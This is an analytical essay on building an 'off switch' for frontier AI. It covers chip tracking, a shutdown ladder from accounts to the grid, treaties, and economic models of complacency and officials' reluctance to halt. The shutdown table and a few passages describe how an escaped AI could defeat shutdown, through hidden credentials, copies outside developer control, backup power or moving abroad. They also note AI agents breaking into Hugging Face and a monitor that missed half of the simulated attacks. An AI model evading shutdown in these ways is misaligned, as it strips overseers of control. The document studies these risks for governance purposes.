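# An AI off switch that may never be used: false reassurance and doubts about resolve

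## What an AI off switch is, and two doubts about building one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. A small number of companies do most of that work, in data centres with many thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers, including many of the companies' own employees, worry that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Some of them want governments to stop frontier AI development. Others, and some of the same people as a fallback, ask only that governments now build the means to stop it and decide later whether to use them.

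An AI off switch is all the technical, legal and institutional means needed to stop the training or running of frontier AI, whether or not anyone decides to use them. Barnett and Scher (2025) set out the idea at length in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They are on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which regards human extinction as the likely result of building smarter-than-human AI with today's methods.

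A halt is a government-imposed or internationally agreed stop to training or running AI, whereas a pause is a temporary stop that a company imposes on itself and can end when it likes. Barnett and Scher have in mind a worldwide halt that could last decades, until researchers had good grounds for thinking that work could resume safely.

### What would have to exist

In practice, stopping frontier AI starts with finding the chips it runs on. Barnett and Scher give four reasons for starting there: large collections of chips are hard to hide, advanced training needs a great many of them, they are easy to count, and they come from very few suppliers. A companion paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), grades some three dozen measures by technical readiness. Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres and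 verifiably shutting down a chip factory all rate "high", meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. Chips that report their own location and chips that enforce limits on their own use rate "low", meaning that not even a working prototype exists. Broadly, the measures that are ready are those that inspectors and customs officers could carry out, rather than those that engineers would have to build into the hardware. About a year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concluded that the international proposals depend on chip-level metering and enforcement that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on.

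Finding the machines does not settle who can turn them off. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that each level of the technology has its own "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the model. Each level also allows narrow or broad action, from disconnecting a single chip to disconnecting a whole data centre, and the broader the action, the more it disrupts bystanders. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arranged the options for stopping an out-of-control system in the United States as a ladder that begins with monitoring and ends at the electricity grid. Its shutdown rungs, with chip-level control added at the end, look like this:

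| Level | Action | Who holds the control | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Revoke the system's credentials and disconnect it voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The system may hold credentials that no human knows about |
| Model | Shut the model down | Developer | Copies may already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| Data centre | Switch off the facility | Data centre operator | The operator may refuse or be out of reach, and a court order takes time |
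| Network | Force carriers to cut the connections | Transit providers, internet exchanges, facility operators | One missed path defeats the cut, and the legal powers fit badly or lack any test |
| Grid | Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system moves abroad |
| Chip | Withhold the permission a chip needs to operate | Whoever issues the permission | Current versions could not withstand determined tampering |

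Legal authority is the weakest part. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut the power to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully. If the firms did not cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even a valid order might accomplish little, since in two recent events data centres kept running on their own generators and batteries after losing their grid connection. The study covers only one country and one kind of emergency, but officials would badly want to act in that emergency, and a deliberate halt to a profitable industry would meet more resistance.

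The last component is agreement between states, because a country that stops alone leaves its rivals free to continue. MIRI's team drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above a set amount of computation and verify the ban by tracking chips and checking what they do. The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a limit on chips alone would gradually stop working. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, examines how inspectors could check such a research ban. Inspection is easier because few people can currently advance frontier AI and they need computing power to test their ideas, though automating AI research could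 make human researchers less necessary.

### One model, one training run, or the whole frontier

The popular phrase "kill switch" runs together three tasks of very different difficulty.

Shutting down one deployed model is easy while its developer controls the servers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local switch is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. Knowing when to use the switch is harder. After AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a system in which an AI monitor alerts staff, who must suspend the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes that system and a test that ran Anthropic's monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated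 attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half of them in all ten. Shutdown also becomes much harder once copies have spread. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues note, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

A company can stop its own training run at will, but a government first needs to know that the run is happening. The size of a frontier run makes it easier to detect, because it uses thousands of chips in places that inspectors can visit. But stopping a run doesn't affect models that already exist, including any dangerous ones already in circulation. Barnett and colleagues therefore distinguish the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference (running a finished model) and post-training (further training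 that adds or sharpens abilities).

Stopping frontier development everywhere requires all of this at once, in every country with enough chips, for years. Vermeer calls intervention on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do". Yet this is what MIRI wants an off switch to do. Success at the easier tasks is weak evidence that this one is possible. A company's ability to take its chatbot offline in a minute doesn't show whether the United States and China could jointly stop the next generation of models.

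As of December 2026, the available off switches are mostly the companies' own shutdown procedures, together with US powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. There is also a framework for releasing new models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework's text by mid-October. Chips that need a licence to run and any international agreement to halt are still proposals, as is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their own products.

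### The case for building first and deciding later

MIRI wants a halt but does not think it can get one yet. Barnett and Scher write that consensus and political will are lacking, so their main request is to "preserve the option to halt". They argue that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that humanity should be able to stop it, and that building this ability commits nobody to using it. The monitoring this requires would also help against terrorists and other misusers, so governments that doubt the extinction argument would still have some reason to fund it.

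MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version from April 2026, notes that the infrastructure could take years to build. A government that waited for a consensus on halting before it started building would reach that consensus without the means to act on it. Delay also makes the job harder, because chips spread to more places, algorithms improve, and more countries may learn to make advanced chips. Barnett and colleagues conclude that without serious effort now it will be difficult to halt later, "even if there is will to do so". *The Closing Window* (2026) centres its analysis on this danger, and defines what is worth preserving as governments' capacity to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks. Time remains a problem after a halt begins. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled an agreement between two rival powers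 and found that if the stock of computing power keeps growing while the frontier stands still, a country that cheats in secret can reach that frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made the case for an off switch to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 26 November 2025, after a member who had read MIRI's work asked about it. According to Canada's House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), Bourgon said the world needs to be able to make agreements to stop pushing the AI frontier, and to verify and enforce them. "We certainly don't have the political will to do anything like that," Bourgon said, but argued that the option should exist. Bourgon also conceded that the name misleads people, since building an off switch would not shut down all AI development.

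A weaker form of the idea has support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked for the ability to slow development, and many of them may never want a halt. One would expect this if MIRI is right that the option of a halt can attract people who would oppose the halt itself.

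Barnett and Scher list when to use the switch among their unsolved research questions. They note that false alarms could be costly, but that if the switch is pressed too late, "humanity loses". They expect that a "warning shot", an accident or near-disaster that makes the danger plain, might supply the missing will. But they acknowledge that the same evidence may convince some people and not others, and MIRI's summary adds that a catastrophe could come without any such warning. Their historical examples are only partly reassuring. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals show that states sometimes give up dangerous technologies, but Barnett and Scher concede that those technologies usually offered modest short-term benefits. AI is likely to be extremely useful to economies and armies until the moment it would have to be stopped.

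### Two doubts

That concession leads to the more serious of the two doubts, the credibility problem. Any off switch needs a trigger, the condition that ought to set off a halt, and the people in charge might do nothing when it is met. By then a halt might wipe out much investment, interrupt services that hospitals and ministries rely on, and seem to hand the lead to a rival. Vermeer sees this problem even within a single company: "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making the national version of the argument in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

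MIRI has a partial answer to Bessent. If the obstacle is that China would carry on, a system that lets each side verify that the other has stopped would partly remove it, so building the switch would make its use more likely. Governments lack the will in 2026 partly because they lack the tools. This is a good reply about rivalry, but it does much less to address money and dependence, which would make a government reluctant to stop even if every rival had agreed to.

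The complacency problem concerns the years before any trigger. If people believe that someone can always stop AI later, they have less reason to be careful now. A company might train a riskier model than it otherwise would, or a legislator might let a bill on safety testing drop. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because one expects something or someone else to limit the loss. President Trump has expressed such a belief, saying of dangerous robots that "we always have something to stop them". Axios, which quoted the remark, reported in the same article that no actual red button exists. So a switch can reassure people before anyone has built it, though one politician's remark cannot show whether such beliefs change what people do.

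How much harm each problem does depends on the other. If nobody believes that a government would ever use its off switch, nobody relaxes because of it, and an unused switch at worst wastes the effort of building it. If people trust the switch and the government does use it, some of them will have taken more risks than they should have, but the halt will limit the damage if it comes in time. The worst case is that everyone trusts the switch but the government never uses it. People then give up other precautions for protection that never comes, and they end up less safe than if no one had built the switch.

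The danger, therefore, is that people will trust the switch more than officials' willingness to use it justifies. This gap could stay hidden for a long time, because a new statute or a successful drill at one data centre can build trust over the years, while officials' resolve may be tested only once, and late. A law that creates the power to halt AI systems without making it harder for officials to leave that power unused would widen the gap. Making the government's promise to act more binding could narrow it, but if that works, people will trust the switch more and some will take less care, which is the complacency problem again.

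## Theory: when a switch lowers caution and when it goes unused

Economists and psychologists studied false reassurance and doubts about resolve long before anyone proposed an off switch for AI. Their theories identify what the outcome depends on, though they can't predict how ministers or AI companies will behave. Simple arithmetic shows how sensitive the outcome is to those factors.

### Two reasons to take less care

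Insurance is the standard case of moral hazard. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) points out that a driver visibly insured against everything has "no incentive to avoid accident", so other drivers have to give way. Insurers can limit the problem by attaching conditions to a policy. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) models a company that chooses how much effort to put into preventing errors. The insured company prefers greater effort when it cuts the error rate a lot at modest cost, and the insurer can encourage that effort by writing quality requirements into the contract.

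A government that builds an off switch gives AI companies something like free insurance. If a risky model works well, the company keeps the profit, and if it goes badly, a halt limits the damage. Companies already bear only part of the damage they could do. *Idea*, a post that proposes fallback plans for widely used AI systems, argues that a large catastrophe would fall on the whole of society, while the profits from keeping a system running go mostly to its developer and customers. Unlike insurance, though, a halt also costs the company its revenue, so a company that expects one may become more careful.

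Moral hazard also weakens as the disaster gets worse, since executives cannot pass human extinction on to somebody else. Risk compensation does not have this limit, because people who feel safer take more risk to get something else they want, such as speed, even when they bear the consequences themselves. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 by arguing that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more aggressively, which cancelled the benefit of federal safety standards. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the concept in HIV prevention, later work showed Peltzman's result to be wrong, but the idea spread anyway.

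The psychologist Gerald Wilde developed the strongest version, risk homeostasis. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk people are willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains the theory with a thermostat analogy. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept, and speed up or slow down until the two match. In this theory, better brakes or wider roads change how people drive, but over time they do not change how many people crash. Only a change in the accepted level of risk does that, much as only a new thermostat setting changes a house's average temperature.

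Some papers treat moral hazard and risk compensation as the same thing. One of them, *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, gives an example close to the AI case. If a search engine offers to monitor its users' queries for signs of disease, users may assume that it will alert them when they need a doctor, and stay at home without an alert even when they think they should go. An off switch with a published trigger could have the same effect if people take the absence of a halt as evidence that all is well. Researchers who study solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, similarly worry that it could make people less willing to cut emissions.

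### A simple model of complacency

A toy model shows how much people can relax before a switch stops reducing risk. Suppose that without a switch the risk of an AI disaster over some period is p₀. With a switch, people relax and the risk before any halt rises to p₁. Let r be the probability that, when a disaster is on its way, officials order a halt in time and it works. The remaining risk is p₁(1 − r). The switch helps only if this is lower than p₀, so r must exceed 1 − p₀/p₁.

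If people relax a little and the danger rises from 10% to 12%, r needs to exceed only 1/6. If the danger doubles to 20%, r must exceed 1/2. That is demanding because r is the chance that someone notices the trigger has been met, officials act, and the equipment works. If each step has an independent 80% chance of success, r is about 51%, barely above 1/2.

Wilde's theory gives an extreme answer to how far people will relax: they continue until the risk they perceive is back at p₀. Let b be the probability with which they believe that the switch will be used and will work. They perceive a risk of p₁(1 − b), so they let the danger rise to p₀/(1 − b). The true risk is then p₀(1 − r)/(1 − b), which is worse than having no switch exactly when b exceeds r. With p₀ at 10%, the results look like this:

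| Belief in the switch (b) | True chance that it saves the day (r) | Danger before any halt (p₁) | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 5% |

In the third row people feel exactly as safe as they did before anyone built the switch, but they face three times the risk. In the second row they have judged the switch correctly, and it has made them no safer. That needn't be a waste, since they have presumably used the extra margin to get better AI sooner at the same risk. The harm comes from overconfidence. (The formula breaks down for anyone more than 90% sure of the switch, who could not get the perceived risk back up to 10% even by making the disaster otherwise certain.)

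Few people would relax as completely as Wilde's theory predicts, but a badly overrated switch can do harm even if they relax much less. In the third row, full relaxation raises the danger by 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%. With r at 40%, the switch stops being useful once the danger passes 16.7%, which takes only a sixth of that increase.

In Wilde's theory, the risk people accept can differ for long from the risk they face only if they consistently misjudge it, and on the roads, experience corrects most misjudgements. When Sweden and Iceland changed from driving on the left to driving on the right, serious accidents fell sharply at first. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, they returned to the old trend once drivers discovered that the roads weren't as dangerous as they had feared. Drivers get this kind of feedback every day, but nobody gets it about an AI halt, so b could stay well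 above r for years.

The model also treats everyone as one person, although some people create the danger and others are supposed to restrain them. If lawmakers relax, a company can become less careful even if it has no opinion about the switch. Weak protection can also do harm through the way companies respond to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and the specialists who adapt it, each choosing how much to invest in performance and in safety, and concludes that weak safety rules can backfire. The paper is about minimum standards, so it supports the general worry but does not bear directly on off switches.

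### What it takes to order a halt

So far r has been a fixed number, but officials' decisions largely determine it. Weather forecasters' standard method for analysing such decisions is the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to 1922. For example, a road authority can pay C to grit the roads, or do nothing and lose L if ice forms. Gritting saves money on average when the probability of ice exceeds C/L.

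A halt poses the same kind of choice. Let p be the probability of disaster if development continues, C the loss from halting and D the damage that a halt would avert. A government that weighs expected losses orders a halt only if pD is greater than C, that is, if p exceeds C/D. Suppose that D is 1,000 in some unit and that C is 20 early on, when few people depend on frontier AI, so p must exceed 2%. If officials estimate the risk at 1% from the evidence at that stage, they decline to halt, because the expected damage is 10 and the loss from halting is 20.

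Some years later, the evidence suggests a 10% risk, ten times the earlier estimate. But companies have meanwhile built data centres, and hospitals and banks have rebuilt their work around the models, so C has risen to 200 and the required probability to 20%. Officials decline again because the expected damage is 100 and a halt would cost 200. At the original cost, a 10% risk would have been five times the level needed to justify a halt. If the estimated risk and the cost always rise in step, the risk stays at half the required probability and officials never order a halt, even though they weigh the same things in the same way each time.

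If a rival country carries on and half the danger remains, a halt averts only half of D, so the required probability doubles.

| Situation | Cost of halt (C) | Full damage (D) | Share averted | Probability required | Is 10% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no rival | 20 | 1,000 | All | 2% | Yes, but the evidence is still at 1% |
| Late, no rival | 200 | 1,000 | All | 20% | No |
| Late, rival carries on | 200 | 1,000 | Half | 40% | No |
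| Late, damage has doubled | 200 | 2,000 | All | 10% | Exactly break-even |
| Late, damage has grown tenfold | 200 | 10,000 | All | 2% | Yes |
| Late, damage has grown tenfold, rival carries on | 200 | 10,000 | Half | 4% | Yes |

The lower rows of the table contain the best reply to this pessimism. More capable AI is more useful, which raises C, but it could also do more harm, which raises D. If the two grow at the same rate, their ratio doesn't change, so the required probability stays at 2% and the evidence overtakes it easily. For someone who expects human extinction, D is so large that C/D is close to zero at any plausible C, and a small probability of disaster is enough to justify a halt. This is roughly MIRI's position. The credibility problem is therefore most severe for serious but limited disasters, or for officials who do not count the whole of D. An official who counts only a tenth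 of the damage, because most of it would fall on other countries or after the next election, needs ten times the probability. Two governments that agree on how likely a disaster is could still disagree about a halt solely because they count different shares of the damage.

When the two models are combined, complacency can partly offset officials' reluctance to use the switch. If people relax and the danger rises to 50%, it exceeds even the 40% that a government with a rival requires, so officials who knew the true danger would act. But they have only an estimate of p, and complacent people are likely to have cut back on the testing that would correct it.

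### How much a rival changes

The assumption that a rival leaves half the danger in place is only a placeholder. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled rivalry in several linked papers, using illustrative inputs largely from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies during the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at everything. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule in their joint interest, it lasts 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. Each company gains from arriving early but bears only a share of the risk that its speed adds. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry is much less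 safe than it would be under the common rule.

In Gan's model of two rival powers, a country that halts alone also slows its rival for about a year, even if the rival doesn't stop. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, that flow dries up as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This effect would not last through a halt of decades. Some milder measures can do net harm in the model. A monthly limit on risk, for instance, reduces the danger from the leader's own systems but raises the danger for the world, because it slows the leader most at the end, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

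*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that when the winner stands to gain less, states can agree to a mutual pause even if the expected harm from losing control of AI is lower. Some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also makes a pause easier to sustain, because neither side is sure there is a race to win. This is a problem for any plan to wait for better evidence, because a demonstration that an AI system is dangerous may also show that superintelligence is possible.

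*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) casts further doubt on late halts. It describes two companies that can each pause or race while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the companies are equally capable, both pause unless their capabilities are too far above what safety research can handle, in which case they race. The cost-loss rule implies the opposite, because under that rule more danger always strengthens the case for stopping. The companies probably race because a company far ahead of safety research would have to wait a long time before it could resume. If so, an off switch is more likely to be used for a modest overshoot than for a large one.

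### Plans that are best only in advance

In the cost-loss example, the cost of a halt rose partly because companies expected that no halt would come. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why such expectations can defeat a sensible plan even when the government is competent, far-sighted and shares everyone else's goals. The problem is time inconsistency, where a plan is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

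Their example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are there, it is better to protect them with dams and levees. The government announces that it won't pay for any, and if people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But each of them knows that if he and others build, the government will have good reason to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. The government makes the best choice available at every stage, but the result is an outcome that nobody would have chosen at the start.

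The mathematics takes only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies now and later, let x₁ and x₂ be what people do now and later, and let S be the shared social goal. When the second period arrives, the government treats x₁ as settled and chooses the π₂ that makes S as large as possible from there. But x₁ depended on what people expected π₂ to be. The best overall plan has to include that effect, which appears in Kydland and Prescott's equations as an extra term:

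∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁)

X₁ and X₂ are the rules that link people's behaviour to policy. The first factor measures how much expected future policy changes what people do now, and the bracket measures how much that change matters for the goal. Choosing the best policy one period at a time gives the best result only if the first factor or the bracket is zero. The later government has no reason to consider how its decision affected earlier choices, because those choices have already been made. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is not caused by short-sightedness.

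For an AI halt, neither factor is likely to be zero. Suppose a government announces that it will stop development if certain dangerous abilities appear. Investors ask whether it would really do so with a large part of the economy at stake. If they think not, they keep building, which makes a halt more costly and therefore less likely. In the cost-loss example, if everyone expects a halt, companies invest cautiously, C stays at 20, the required probability stays at 2%, and the government halts when the evidence passes that level. If everyone expects no halt, companies invest heavily, C reaches 200, and the government does nothing at 10%. Either expectation could thus come true for the same government, depending on what people believed about it at the outset.

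Governments do keep some such promises. Kydland and Prescott's other example is the patent. Once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it, but governments generally keep protecting inventors because they set patent policy as a standing rule, with its effect on future inventors in mind. Kydland and Prescott mention a similar remedy for the flood plain, a law against building there. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* adds that the public learns from experience. After a flood, the victims deserve sympathy and a bailout looks desirable, so people who have seen past bailouts discount the promise that there will be no more. Later economists have shown that a government can sometimes make its promises believable by building a reputation for keeping its word. This works best for decisions that recur, such as setting interest rates, but a government may face the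 choice to halt frontier AI only once.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A government can also get stuck because it learns too late that change is needed. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described this as a "dilemma of control". Unlike time inconsistency, it does not depend on people anticipating policy. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the central passage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, the technology has become part of economic and social life, and changing it is expensive, difficult and slow. In the cost-loss model, p becomes clear only as C rises.

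Halting a technology becomes harder over time for political as well as economic reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma in practice, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct later control. These groups can make a halt less likely just by making it politically harder for the officials who would order it, even if the cost to society as a whole does not rise.

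The first half of the dilemma fits AI less well than the second. Many researchers believe they can already foresee the need for control and are asking for it while the technology is still developing. But experts disagree about the danger, which leaves a government that needs consensus to act in much the same position as if nobody had foreseen it.

Collingridge's remedy was to stop relying on better forecasts and to make decisions that people can reverse if they prove wrong. The argument for an off switch is very similar, so its supporters can fairly cite the dilemma in their favour. But if hospitals and ministries come to depend on frontier AI, the decision to use it may become harder to reverse every year, even if the switch works perfectly. On Collingridge's reasoning, a government that wants to be able to stop AI would have to limit that dependence as well as install controls on chips.

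### Binding a future government

One response to these problems is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes backing out of a plan or makes it impossible. Schelling's classic essay argues that a negotiator can, paradoxically, gain by giving up freedom of choice. Take a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he simply refuses to go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then see that the buyer's incentives have changed and that he really won't go higher.

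Schelling goes through several ways of doing this, and most have some counterpart in an AI halt:

- **Law.** A negotiator whose limits are fixed by statute can't concede what the statute forbids. A legislature could likewise order an agency to halt training once a trigger is met, where an ordinary emergency law would only allow it to. The economist David Henderson sees the US Constitution, with independent judges to enforce it, as an answer to the same problem.
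- **An agent with other incentives.** A principal can hand the decision to someone whose pay or professional standing depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the other costs. A regulator with no responsibility for economic growth would be an example.
- **Reputation.** Leaders can stake their standing so publicly on a promise that breaking it would disgrace them.
- **Removing the choice.** A time lock keeps a bank's own staff from opening the vault under threat. Chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence would reverse the default in a similar way, because a halt would then happen unless officials acted to prevent it.

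Schelling was just as interested in how commitments fail. The third party to a bet can release the buyer from it, perhaps for a small payment, so a contract often just moves the negotiation to the third party. A legislature that passed a binding rule can repeal it in an emergency session. Schelling also observed that a party who wants to retreat looks for a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment", and that an opponent can help by finding ambiguities in it. A trigger such as "unacceptable risk" is vague enough to allow many reinterpretations. And if others cannot see whether the condition has been met, a party can break its commitment without harming its reputation. A commitment therefore needs a trigger that outsiders can observe and that is hard to argue about. Such a trigger is difficult to write for the dangerous abilities of an AI model.

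Committing early also has a drawback, because the government has to fix the rule before it knows the facts. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how long development is delayed. In the main scenario, the danger from the final model starts at about 57 times the cap. Safety research would have to halve it almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even with every chip devoted to the task. Development as a whole may last no more than 30 months. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and if it is less than about 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. A government that made both might therefore have to break one, however strong its resolve.

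Waiting is also risky if AI systems become parties that need to be restrained. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that a commitment device between humans and AI must bind a party that may later be smart enough to get around its enforcement. Such a device is most likely to work if people create it while they still have leverage. This argument assumes AI far more capable than its overseers, but it is a reason to accept an imperfect commitment now rather than wait for a well-informed one.

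### A threat that works may never need carrying out

Schelling's account of threats suggests that an unused switch, which the argument so far has treated as a failure, could equally be a success. If a threat deters, nobody has to carry it out, and "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." A switch that companies fear might sit unused for decades because they avoid coming close to triggering it. In a well-known case, the European Central Bank's 2012 bond-buying programme calmed markets without buying a single bond.

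This also conflicts with the complacency model, which assumed that belief in the switch makes people relax. A halt would rescue the public but would be closer to a punishment for an AI company, so a company that believes in the switch may take more care. Similarly, drivers may speed up if they count on an ambulance but slow down if they expect speed cameras. Suppose that fear of a halt leads companies to reduce the danger from 10% to 6%. With r at 40%, the true risk is 3.6%. Even if the government is bluffing and r is zero, the risk is 6%, which is still lower than the 10% without a switch. Overconfidence in the switch was harmful in the first model, but here it helps as long as nobody tests whether the government would use it.

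Two AI scenarios rest on this logic. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and note that the threat alone could keep progress slow. They consider that world dangerous and doubt its stability, partly because it requires each side to see clearly what the other is doing. Gan describes an agreement between two rivals in which neither cheats because the other would detect it in time and resume development. That threat is believable because resuming would serve the injured party's own interest. But deterrence requires more monitoring as chip stocks grow. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last about 19 months before the monitoring costs more than it is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

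For the threat of a halt to deter a company, the company's own caution must also affect whether the halt comes. If the trigger is a level of capability that any developer might reach, a company gains nothing by being cautious and may rush to earn what it can before the deadline. If one reckless company can bring a halt on the whole industry, careful companies suffer for its behaviour. Schelling insists that a threat fails if the threatener would have no reason to carry it out, unless he can change or display his incentives. A government that would plainly lose by halting its own AI industry is in that position. Deterrence can make using the switch unnecessary, but only if companies already believe that the government would use it.

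### Whether being able to stop makes people willing to

Another objection to the credibility problem is that officials' present reluctance is weak evidence of how they would behave if they had a working switch. People who believe that something can't be stopped have no reason to decide whether it should be. In a talk called *Building an Off Switch for AI*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said the feeling that "we really can't stop things" had become widespread in conversations about AI. One of her examples was the journalist Ezra Klein's reading of the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board meant to restrain the company seemed unable to do so. On this view, nobody builds a way to stop AI because nobody expects to stop it, and people then take the lack of one as proof that stopping is impossible.

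A visible, tested switch would take away that excuse. A minister who could halt development and chose not to would have to defend that choice rather than just express regret. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the case for "building the brakes" is quite strong and that the hard questions are about how restraint would work in practice, above all between countries.

The cost-loss model shows the limit of this argument. If verification makes a rival stop too, a halt averts all of the damage instead of half, and the probability required to justify it falls from 40% to 20%. That is a large gain, and it comes from changing what a halt achieves as well as how people feel about it. But the evidence in the example supports a probability of only 10%. Money and dependence account for the remaining gap.

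The fallback plans proposed in *Idea* could reduce the cost of a halt, C, by having every important user of an AI system work out in advance how to switch it off quickly without serious damage to the job it does. If such plans reduced C from 200 to 80 and the rival had also stopped, the required probability would fall to 8%, and evidence of a 10% risk would be enough for the government to order a halt. If the rival had not stopped, the required probability would be 16%, and the government would still do nothing.

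## Experiments and field studies: does protection make people less careful?

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether an AI off switch makes people less careful. Two studies of AI come fairly close. The other evidence comes from roads, rivers and climate policy, where researchers have looked for the same effect for decades.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. But winners who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings, and the risk grew with the share of rounds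 they had played Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10% for some pairs and 60% or 90% for others.

A fallback that limits losses should work like a lower maximum risk, so moral hazard should show up as more Unsafe play when the maximum is lower. The planned comparison, between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, showed no significant difference. Players responded more to each other. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, and players who had fallen behind took more risks than those in the lead. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would mostly hurt other people. If companies behave like these players, whether a switch would restrain their rivals matters more than how far it would limit their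 own losses.

The other study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), is a survey that asked AI researchers to imagine working at a tech company and coming to believe that its most advanced model had subjective experience. Support for the project was 54% among the 178 researchers who heard nothing about safeguards and 22% among the 179 in the "no safeguards" group. Perhaps researchers who hear nothing assume that some safeguards exist. But it is reasonable to prefer a project with safeguards, and the survey did not measure whether anyone took less care.

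### Seat belts and racing cars

In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Peltzman claimed that drivers cancelled out the benefit by taking more risks, based on national trends in road deaths analysed alongside economic and other variables. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that deaths among people in cars fell but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists rose. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he stated most confidently, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The abstract of Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) is more cautious about the cause, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

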